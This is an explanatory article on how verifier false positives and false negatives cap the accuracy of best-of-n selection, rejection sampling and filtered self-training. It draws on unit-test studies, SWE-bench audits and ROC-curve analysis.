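# How verifier errors limit best-of-n selection and filtered self-training

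## When filtering a model's samples helps

Sampling a language model several times on one problem yields different outputs, and often only some are correct. Filtering means checking each output with a verifier and keeping the ones that pass. A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output without certain knowledge of whether it is correct. Examples include unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones; reward models, which are neural networks that score answers; language models that act as judges; and scripts that compare a final number with an answer key. All of these verifiers make mistakes, and the value of filtering depends on how many mistakes they make and what kind.

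*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system for solving programming contest problems. Its developers sampled up to a million programs per problem, ran each one on the example tests in the problem statement, and discarded those that failed, which were more than 99% of the total. They then grouped the remaining programs to select at most ten submissions, and the contest's hidden tests determined whether any of them solved the problem. The example tests are a weak verifier because problems in the test set had only 1.7 of them on average, and a program can easily pass one or two examples but fail on an input they don't cover.

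A user can take one of the surviving programs as the answer. In best-of-n, the user draws n samples and returns the one the verifier scores highest; in rejection sampling, the user keeps drawing until the verifier accepts one. The other use of the survivors is as training data. Filtered self-training means training a model on those of its own samples that the verifier accepts, and one cycle of sampling, filtering and training is a round. (Developers also say "rejection sampling" for this practice of keeping all accepted samples to train on.)

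According to *FailForge* (2026), most training pipelines for code-writing agents keep the runs that pass verification and discard the rest. *Marathoner* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a smaller model was trained on 40,820 runs that had passed every unit test. The runs came from a different model, Kimi K3, so this was distillation rather than self-training, but the filter works the same way in both. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping failed runs from the training data raised the share of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, by 2.4%. Over repeated rounds of training, the filter may prevent damage more than it adds skill. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model that started at 45.5% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 fell to 41.4%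 after five rounds of training on its own unfiltered solutions. When a check on the final answer was used to filter the solutions, it ended at 46.2%.

### The quantities involved

For a given problem and model, the base rate, p, is the share of the model's unfiltered samples that are correct. On the same samples, the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it accepts a correct one, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A wrong sample that the verifier accepts is a false positive, and a correct sample that it rejects is a false negative.

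Precision is the share of accepted samples that are correct. Users of filtered answers and developers of filtered training sets care about precision, which is easy to confuse with the FPR. The AlphaCode paper uses "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that turned out to be wrong on inspection. AlphaCode's developers cut this share from 62% to 4% by adding tests to their dataset, which raised precision from 38% to 96%. The FPR, as used here, is the share of all the model's wrong programs that were accepted. It was probably far smaller than 62% even before the new tests, since nearly all samples were wrong and nearly all of the wrong ones failed the tests.

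Coverage is the probability that at least one of n samples is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, coverage equals 1 − (1 − p)^n. It is an upper bound on the accuracy of any selection method, because a verifier cannot select a correct answer that the model never produced.

Verifier errors also differ in whether they repeat. A fresh error comes from randomness in the check. For example, a language-model judge that samples its verdict may pass a flawed proof once and reject it the next time. A fixed error recurs whenever the verifier checks the same output. If no test feeds a program an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists will pass however often someone reruns the tests. The distinction doesn't change the error rates of a single check, but it matters when someone checks the same output twice. Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an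 FPR of 0.1, and a user requires two passes. If the errors are fresh, the double check has a TPR of 0.81 and an FPR of 0.01, which makes it a much better filter. If they are fixed, the rates stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) uses "blind-spot rate" for the fraction of a model's errors that the verifier accepts, which is the FPR. It describes repeated filtering and retraining as removing the errors a verifier can detect and keeping those it cannot. This description fits fixed errors best, because a fresh error has a new chance of being caught at every check.

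### What one check does to the odds

Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. With 1,000 samples on a problem with a base rate of 0.2, it accepts 180 of the 200 correct samples and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so precision is 180/260, or 69%. With 1,000 samples on a harder problem with a base rate of 0.02, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct samples and 98 of the 980 wrong ones, and precision drops to 16%. The verifier's error rates are the same on both problems, but precision is lower on the harder one because more of the samples are wrong.

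Bayes' rule gives the general result. The probability that a sample is correct, given that the verifier accepted it, is the probability of "correct and accepted" divided by the probability of "accepted":

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive this expression as the accuracy of rejection sampling on a single problem. Subtracting p from both sides and simplifying shows when filtering helps at all:

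precision − p = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

If p is strictly between 0 and 1 and the verifier accepts some samples, every factor on the right is positive except possibly TPR − FPR, so precision exceeds the base rate exactly when TPR exceeds FPR. If the two rates are equal, the verdict is independent of correctness, and accepted samples are correct as often as raw ones. If FPR is larger, accepted samples are correct less often than raw ones.

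Filtering helps when the verifier accepts correct samples at a higher rate than wrong ones. This requirement is very weak, since a verifier that accepts 51% of correct samples and 50% of wrong ones meets it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a "positive generation-verification gap" as selected answers being more accurate than single ones. An accept-or-reject filter that returns only accepted answers produces such a gap when its verifier meets the requirement.

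Real verifiers can still fail the condition on particular problems, and strict verifiers are no safer than lenient ones. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 1.72 million human submissions already known to be right or wrong and ran them against the tests in CodeContests, the dataset AlphaCode's developers published. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. Since they accepted at most 10% of either group, they may have accepted wrong programs at a higher rate than correct ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the rejection of correct programs to invalid test inputs and to problems with several right answers for which the dataset had no suitable checker.

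Getting some gain is easy, then. Getting output that one can rely on is much harder, and the odds form of Bayes' rule makes this plain. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a base rate of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. In these terms

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) · p / (1 − p)

Filtering multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 9 for the verifier in the example, whatever the problem. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, or 69% precision. Odds of 1 to 49, a base rate of 0.02, become only 9 to 49, or about 16%. Reaching 90% precision from that base rate requires final odds of 9 to 1, so TPR/FPR must be at least 9 × 49 = 441. Even a verifier that never rejects a correct sample could then accept no more than about one in 441 wrong samples.

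| Base rate | Precision with TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1 | TPR/FPR needed for 90% precision | Highest FPR allowed if TPR is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 9 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 36 | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 171 | 0.53% |
| 0.02 | 16% | 441 | 0.20% |

At a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio of the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) to its false positive rate (FPR), so a verifier that seldom rejects correct answers is not necessarily the better filter. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a pool of eight language-model judges accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones on MATH-500, a ratio of 1.8. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that rejects 39.2% of correct responses but accepts only 2.0% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 30. At a base rate of 0.2, precision would be 31% with the judges and 88%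 with the reward model. The comparison is only illustrative, since the two sets of rates come from different data, and the wrong responses in the reward model's test were synthetic corruptions that may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. The stricter filter also needs more samples: Dorner and colleagues note that rejection sampling at base rate p takes on average 1/(TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)) draws to get the first acceptance, which comes to fewer than two for the judges and about seven for the reward model.

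There is also direct evidence that accepted solutions to harder problems are less trustworthy. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to eight solutions per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B and accepted those whose final answers matched a key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected solution. Mathematics PhDs then graded 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. They judged 28% of the solutions wrong in the group that took two attempts, 35% in the group that took three or four, and 49% in the group that took five to eight.

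With 100 solutions per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is very unlikely to be. All these solutions had matched the answer key, so the errors the graders found must mostly have been flawed reasoning behind a right answer or mistakes in the key. The formula predicts this upward trend when the base rate falls, but the trend doesn't show that the base rate is the only cause, because the verifier's FPR may also be higher on hard problems. Rao and colleagues hold the FPR fixed in their analysis for lack of data. When two language models regraded larger samples of accepted solutions in the same experiment, the error rates showed the same upward trend but were far lower, at roughly half the human graders' figure with one model and roughly a quarter with the other.

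### Drawing n samples

Best-of-n and its relatives add one more ingredient, the number of draws. Consider a user who draws n samples, checks them all, and returns one of the accepted samples at random. If the verifier accepts none, the user has no answer, and this counts as a failure. (Best-of-n with a pass-or-fail score is nearly the same procedure, except that it returns a rejected sample when nothing passes.)

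Write a = TPR·p for the probability that a given sample is both correct and accepted, and s = a + FPR·(1 − p) for the probability that it is accepted at all. The verifier rejects all n samples with probability (1 − s)^n, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Whichever accepted sample the user then picks is correct with probability a/s, because the number of other samples that passed carries no information about this one. Multiplying the two gives the success rate, a formula that Iyengar also states and proves:

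success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The fraction a/s is the precision from the previous formula. As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success approaches a/s, the ceiling for this kind of selection. For a base rate of 0.05, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02, a is 0.045, s is 0.064, and the ceiling is 70%.

| Samples drawn (n) | At least one accepted | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5% |
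| 10 | 48% | 34% | 40% |
| 30 | 86% | 61% | 79% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 70% | 99% |

With a single draw, filtering lowers the success rate from 5% to 4.5%, because the verifier rejects one in ten correct samples and there is no other sample to fall back on. With two draws, filtering already does better than returning one unchecked sample. Up to about ten draws, success stays fairly close to coverage, and the verifier's false positives have little effect. By 100 draws, the samples include a correct program 99% of the time, but the user ends up with one only 70% of the time. Drawing a thousand more would not change that figure, though under this selection rule extra samples never lower the success rate.

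Experiments show a similar flattening. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that majority voting and selection by a reward model stopped improving at around 100 samples, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, continued to rise above 95%. These methods do not pick at random among accepted answers, and the curves average over many problems, so the similarity is only in the shape of the curves.

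The accuracy ceiling depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, while the speed of approach depends on s, the probability that a sample passes. Halving both rates in the example, to 0.45 and 0.01, leaves the ceiling at 70% but raises the number of draws needed to come within 1% of it from 70 to about 142. Cutting only the FPR, to 0.002, raises the ceiling to 96%. More sampling can therefore make up for false negatives, but not for the accuracy lost to false positives. Rejection sampling draws until a sample passes, so its accuracy is a/s from the start, and it needs about 16 draws on average in this example.

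Because of this ceiling, drawing more samples doesn't lower the share of wrong programs in a training set built from the accepted ones. On this problem, ten thousand draws yield about 450 correct accepted programs and 190 wrong ones. A hundred thousand draws yield about ten times as many of each, so about 30% of the training set is still wrong.

### The assumptions behind the formulas

This analysis applies to one problem at a time. When problems differ in difficulty, like the easy and hard tasks in the model of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), one has to compute the success rate for each problem and then average the results. Putting the average base rate into the formula gives a different number, usually one that is too high.

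The derivation also assumes that the samples are independent. This assumption fails if the model revises its previous attempt or sees the verifier's feedback before trying again. It still holds if the verifier makes the same error every time it sees a given output, because each new sample has the same chance of being a wrong output that the verifier accepts. The FPR is the verifier's chance of accepting a wrong output, averaged over the wrong outputs the model tends to produce.

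The third assumption, that TPR and FPR are constants, may not hold. Dorner and colleagues define both rates for a particular pair of generator and verifier, because a test suite that catches one model's obvious errors may miss another's subtle ones. Retraining the model changes the pair, so rates measured before training may not hold afterwards. The rates can also vary between problems. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write executable checks for agent tasks, found that between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejections came from checks that rejected every case on their task, right or wrong. The TPR on such a task is zero, so the formula gives a success rate of zero for every n, even if the average TPR across tasks is high.

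## Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Measuring how often a test suite accepts wrong programs requires a more reliable way to tell which programs are wrong. For two popular coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, larger test suites serve this purpose. Both benchmarks contain short Python tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ pair the same tasks with many more tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, November 2024; ICLR 2026) uses the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the truth, so a program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones is a false positive.

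If the original tests had served both to select and to score programs, every accepted program would have counted as correct. Measured precision would have been 100% even if some of those programs were false positives.

One HumanEval task, for example, requires a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that converted each number to an integer before returning it. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed, but it failed an extended test with decimal numbers. Other accepted programs mishandled empty inputs or ran so slowly on large inputs that they timed out.

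Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. For Command Light, a weak model from Cohere, they drew 1,000 per HumanEval task because so few of its programs passed. They removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every accepted program from every model failed the extended tests, which suggested a faulty checker. They also removed another 43 tasks across the two benchmarks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Dropping these 43 left a verifier with no false negatives on the remaining 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP tasks, so the experiment isolates the effect of false positives.

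### Why a weak model cannot always catch up

Although all the models' programs were checked with the same tests, models with lower single-sample accuracy had a larger share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests. The relationship was close to linear across several model families, including Cohere's Command models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The paper calls this share the false positive rate, but in the terms used here it is one minus precision.

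Precision is also the ceiling for repeated sampling on a single problem, so averaging it over tasks gives the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited samples. A weak model can't match one sample from a strong model, at any budget, if

P(correct | one sample from the strong model) > P(correct | accepted sample from the weak model)

The left side is the strong model's base rate and the right side is the weak model's precision. Suppose the strong model solves 85% of tasks on its first try, while 80% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct. Then the weak model's accuracy stays at or below 80%, however many samples it draws per task. On both benchmarks, some of the models fell short of GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy in this way.

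Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write more fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but the pattern would appear even if the false positive rate stayed the same, because precision falls with the base rate of correct programs. The inequality depends only on precision, so it holds under either explanation.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Precision could not be measured on tasks where none of a model's samples passed, so the paper gives bounds by assuming it was 0 or 1 on all such tasks. Even with 1,000 samples, Command Light had no passing program on a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks, so its range is wide. The effect also came largely from tasks with poor tests. The original tests had precision below 90% on 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, and the link between a model's accuracy and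 its precision was stronger on those tasks. Better tests for those tasks alone would remove much of the gap.

The extended tests can be wrong too. True precision is lower than the paper reports if they still miss some bugs, and higher if they reject correct programs. Some HumanEval tasks don't specify how to handle edge cases, and on one of them a program fails the extended tests because it raises an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues expect such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models about equally, but they did not test this.

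Accepted programs that failed the extended tests were also harder to read. When the researchers asked for particular naming styles, line lengths or comments, these programs met the requirements less often than correct programs did, for every model and every measure.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

The ceiling limits how much extra samples can help, but it isn't a reason to stop sampling if more samples take no extra compute. There is a reason to stop when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, such as when a program with a hidden bug is put into use.

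Stroebl and colleagues studied this case with 200 samples per HumanEval task. They went through the samples in random order until one passed the original tests or they had made K attempts, and they averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings. A correct program earned a reward of 1, and returning no answer earned 0. The penalty for a false positive was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on the setting, and there was no penalty for sampling.

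When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program, the average reward peaked at five or fewer attempts for all four models shown, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and fell with further attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero, because even on the first try the expected loss from false positives exceeded the expected gain from correct programs.

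This is surprising at first, since each attempt is independent of the ones before it and has the same chance of success on a given task. The explanation is that the tasks still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones. The paper's appendix shows this with a model of two kinds of task, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and a sample solves one with probability 0.87. Hard tasks make up the other 42%, and a sample solves one with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so TPR is 1 and FPR is 0.25. Precision on the two kinds of task is

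easy: 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.25 · 0.13) = 96%

hard: 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.25 · 0.87) = 37%

The first attempt returns a correct program with probability 0.58 · 0.87 + 0.42 · 0.13 = 0.559 and a wrong one with probability 0.25 · (0.58 · 0.13 + 0.42 · 0.87) = 0.110. The first program passes the tests on 90% of the easy tasks but only 35% of the hard ones, so most second attempts are on hard tasks. Multiplying each group's contribution by the chance that its first attempt failed the tests, which is 0.0975 for easy tasks and 0.6525 for hard ones, gives the probabilities for the second attempt. Multiplying by the same factors again gives those for the third.

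| Attempt | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Correct program returned | False positive returned | Net value at equal cost and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 0.559 | 0.110 | +0.449 |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 0.085 | 0.061 | +0.023 |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 0.028 | 0.039 | −0.011 |

If a false positive costs as much as a correct program is worth, the second attempt still adds a little and the third loses. Later attempts lose as well, because almost every task that remains is hard, and an accepted program on a hard task is more likely to be wrong than right. The best number of attempts is therefore two. (The formula printed in the appendix counts earlier rejections twice. This exaggerates the gains and losses of later attempts but doesn't change their signs, so the best number is the same.)

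More generally, an attempt is worthwhile if the ratio of the probability of a correct program to the probability of a false positive exceeds the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a correct program. This probability ratio is 5.1 on the first attempt, 1.4 on the second and 0.72 on the third. If the harm is 4 times the benefit, a single attempt is best, and if it is more than 5.1 times the benefit, it is best to make none. As more attempts fail, the probability ratio approaches 0.6, its value on hard tasks alone. If the harm is less than 0.6 times the benefit, every further attempt is worthwhile, so no finite number is best.

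This result requires a mix of tasks. On a single problem, the ratio is the same at every attempt, so either every attempt is worth making or none is. A best number of attempts, such as two or five, can arise only when the problems differ in difficulty and the user cannot tell in advance which ones are hard.

This result is easy to confuse with the ceiling. In the two-task model, the user gets a correct program on 56% of tasks after one attempt, 64% after two and 67% after three, and this share approaches 72% without ever falling. More attempts lower the precision of the returned programs, from 84% with one attempt to 72% with unlimited attempts, because they replace missing answers with answers that are often wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, unlimited attempts have a net value of 0.43, slightly less than the 0.45 from a single attempt. The ceiling exists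 whenever the verifier sometimes accepts wrong programs, but the decline occurs only if a wrong answer is also worse than none. A benchmark that gives zero points for both wrong and missing answers will therefore show accuracy leveling off but never falling.

The two-task model explains why a decline can happen, but it assumes one FPR for all tasks, although the paper's data show that some tasks have much poorer tests than others. It also doesn't explain why results differed so much between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs among those returned rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command families it rose much more gradually, so the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when the assumed penalty for a false positive was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference. The penalties are hypothetical,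 since the researchers did not measure the harm a false positive does in any real use.

The experiments cover models available by 2024, short programs, and human-written tests. Someone with a new programming problem often has no such tests and may ask a language model to write them. Model-written tests can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones, and the paper leaves their effect to later work.

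### What the audits of 2026 found

More recent evidence on larger programs comes from audits of SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. In both, a model receives a code repository and a problem description, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. These tests come from the code change that originally solved the problem, and its developers wrote most of them to confirm that one solution. The tests can therefore miss errors that the original patch didn't contain, which raises the FPR, and reject correct patches that work differently, which lowers the TPR. Headlines about "broken" benchmarks often combine these two faults.

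Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for wrong patches that the tests of SWE-bench Verified accept. They had GPT-5 write extra tests for code that the original tests did not cover. GPT-5 also wrote plausible but wrong variants of the official patches, then more tests to catch the variants that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that came from the 30 highest-ranked agents and had passed the original tests. In one task, 25 patches sent a database password to another program without first converting it to text. The original test missed this error because it tried only passwords that were already text. Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

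The 19.8% is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, so precision was about 80%. The FPR may be much higher. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the new tests, so 16.6% of all its patches were false positives. The original tests had rejected another 21.2%. Even if all of those were wrong, the original tests accepted 16.6 of every 37.8 wrong patches, an FPR of 44%, and the FPR was higher if some were correct. Most of the agent's accepted patches were correct mainly because it usually wrote correct patches, and less because the tests filtered out wrong ones.

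These figures depend on the new tests being correct. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found that the new tests for 53 of them required details of the official patch, and corrected those tests before computing the 19.8%. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original 11,041. An earlier set of extra tests, UTBoost, had caught only 105 of the same patches, so an audit that finds few false positives may have used weak tests.

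Human reviewers reject more patches than stronger tests do, but partly for reasons that tests don't check. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects to review 296 patches by five models. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, about half of the patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others only had poor style. The result therefore casts doubt on whether passing the tests makes a patch usable, but it does not mean that half of the patches that pass malfunction.

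OpenAI's audits mostly found the opposite fault, tests that reject correct programs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that weren't in the description, such as the name of a new function, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the description.

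The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed. This choice also made false positives hard to find. If a task's tests accept wrong patches, models will appear to solve it, so it is unlikely to be audited.

Tests that require unstated details can also favor models that have seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning included the parameter's name and the software version that introduced it. The true positive rate (TPR) of such tests so depends on what a model has memorized.

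In the February report, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults included overly strict tests, misleading or incomplete descriptions, and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main problem on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. These two figures count tasks with weak tests, so they are not FPRs, since a weak test may still reject most of the wrong patches it checks. They also leave out any weak tests among the 445 tasks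 that the filter did not flag.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to find overly strict tests automatically. They had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged a task if both concluded that its tests would fail some reasonable correct patch. On tasks with known labels, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. It flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. One of the two models, Claude Opus 5.5, then loosened the tests for the flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously rejected patches passed.

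Not all of those patches were necessarily correct, because loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches for those tasks also passed. METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the original tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have merged a patch on only one of those tasks. The sample is small, and the maintainers also required good style, so they would have turned down a working but untidy patch. The share of rejected patches that were correct therefore remains uncertain.

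One audit estimated both error rates on the same set of patches. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, a rival to SWE-bench Pro, had drawn 30 tasks from each benchmark and run ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. Measured against its judgments, the SWE-bench Pro tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, while the DeepSWE tests accepted 0.3% and rejected 1.1%. The ratio of TPR to FPR is about 9 for SWE-bench Pro and about 330 for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in this result, and the judge also makes mistakes, so the figures need independent confirmation.

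Even so, they show how much the best number of attempts depends on the FPR. If the model of easy and hard tasks used SWE-bench Pro's rates, precision on hard tasks would be 57%, up from 37% under the original assumptions, even though the tests would reject a quarter of correct programs. Every further attempt would then do more good than harm on average, provided a false positive did only as much harm as a correct program did good. If a false positive did twice that much harm, attempts on hard tasks would still do more harm than good.

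## Scored answers to mathematics problems and the limits set by the ROC curve

Unit tests return a pass or a fail. Written solutions to mathematics problems usually come without tests, so users often score them with a reward model or a language-model judge, for example from 0 to 10. Users can then choose the minimum score for accepting an answer. The verifier's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) both depend on this threshold.

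The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, for one problem and one model. When the verifier accepts every answer, both rates are 1, which is the top right corner of the plot. As the threshold rises, the verifier rejects more answers, and the point moves down and to the left until it reaches the origin, where the verifier accepts nothing. T(F) is the TPR at the threshold where the FPR equals F. A score unrelated to correctness gives the diagonal, T(F) = F. A perfect score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so T(F) = 1 for every F.

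An invented example shows which part of the curve matters. A model with a base rate p of 0.2 writes 100,000 answers to one problem, 20,000 of them correct. Verifiers A, B and C each sort the answers into low, middle and top scores. All three give the low score to the same 80,000 answers, of which 8,000 are correct. Each gives its top score to 180 of the remaining answers, and the verifiers differ only in how many of those 180 are correct.

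| Verifier | Correct answers with top score | Wrong answers with top score | Slope of ROC curve at origin | Precision of top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 30 | 20 | 83% |
| B | 36 | 144 | 1 | 20% |
| C | 20 | 160 | 0.5 | 11% |

The slope at the origin is the share of all correct answers that get the top score, divided by the share of all wrong answers that get it. For A, that is 150/20,000 divided by 30/80,000, or 20. The middle score has a precision of about 60% with every verifier.

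### Rejection sampling with an adjustable threshold

When the verifier returns a score, the accuracy of rejection sampling and the average number of draws both depend on the threshold. Dorner and colleagues apply the earlier formulas for precision and average number of draws at each threshold, with T(F) as the TPR and F as the FPR. Accuracy at a given base rate then depends on T(F)/F, the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point on the ROC curve. In the example, a user who accepts middle and top scores keeps 20,000 of the 100,000 answers, 12,000 of them correct, so accuracy is 60% and the average is five draws, whichever verifier scores the answers. A user who accepts only the top score needs 556 draws on average and gets 83% accuracy with A, 20% with B and 11% with C.

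As the threshold rises toward the highest scores, F approaches zero and the line from the origin turns into the tangent to the curve there. Accuracy then approaches the ceiling

T′(0)·p / (T′(0)·p + 1 − p)

where T′(0) is the slope of the curve at the origin. With p = 0.2, slopes of 20, 1 and 0.5 give ceilings of 83%, 20% and 11%. For a pass-or-fail verifier, the curve starts as a straight line with slope TPR/FPR, and the formula gives the ceiling already derived for constant error rates.

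The formula has one exception, which occurs when some correct answers outscore every wrong answer the model can produce. The curve then starts above the origin, so T(0) is greater than zero. A user who accepts only those answers is always right, but needs 1/(T(0)·p) draws on average to get one. If 1% of the correct answers are in this group and the base rate p is 0.2, that is an average of 500 draws.

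### Why best-of-n has the same ceiling

For a given n, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on the base rate and the ROC curve, even though best-of-n has no threshold to set.

Best-of-n fails when a wrong answer outscores all the other samples. Each sample is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a given wrong sample, let F be the share of the model's wrong answers that score higher, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Another sample scores lower if it is one of the remaining 1 − F of wrong answers or one of the 1 − T(F) of correct answers below the same threshold. The probability of this is

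ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

All n − 1 other samples must score lower, and any of the n samples could be the wrong winner. Averaging over F gives the formula that Dorner and colleagues prove for n of at least 2:

accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − (1 − p) · n · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF

With a perfect verifier, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is coverage.

For n = 2, the ROC curve affects accuracy only through the area under it. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The second sample adds p(1 − p)(2 · area − 1) to accuracy, which is zero for a random score and p(1 − p) for a perfect one. For large n, ψ(F)^(n−1) is close to zero except where F and T(F) are both tiny, so only the part of the curve near the origin still affects accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that, as n grows, accuracy approaches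 the same ceiling as for rejection sampling, with the same exception when T(0) is above zero.

The three verifiers have almost the same area under the ROC curve, about 0.75, but their curves have very different slopes at the origin. Their best-of-n accuracy is therefore almost the same when n is small and very different when n is large.

| Samples drawn (n) | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
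|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 55% | 54% | 54% |
| 30 | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| 100 | 64% | 54% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 27% | 19% |
| Limit | 83% | 20% | 11% |

Rejection sampling needs fewer draws than best-of-n to reach the same accuracy. In this example, it reaches 60% with five draws on average, while best-of-5 reaches about 44% with any of the verifiers. Rejection sampling does better because it draws until it gets a high-scoring answer, whereas best-of-5 always draws five, and in a third of cases all five have the low score. However, the user can control the number of draws in rejection sampling only indirectly, through the threshold, and it is difficult to draw the samples in parallel.

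Dorner and colleagues prove this advantage, at an equal average number of draws, for problems on which the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The abstract of the conference version, published at ICLR 2026, omits this condition, but the August 2026 revision adds it. The condition matters in the example because C's curve is not concave. A user who uses 556 draws on C gets 11% accuracy by accepting only answers with the top score, but 29% from best-of-556.

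### When more samples lower accuracy

The slope of the ROC curve at a given score is the ratio of how common that score is among correct answers to how common it is among wrong ones. On a concave curve, this ratio never falls as the score rises, so a higher-scoring answer is at least as likely to be correct as a lower-scoring one. Adding a sample changes the returned answer only if the new sample scores higher, so accuracy can't fall as n grows. Dorner and colleagues prove the same result from the integral formula.

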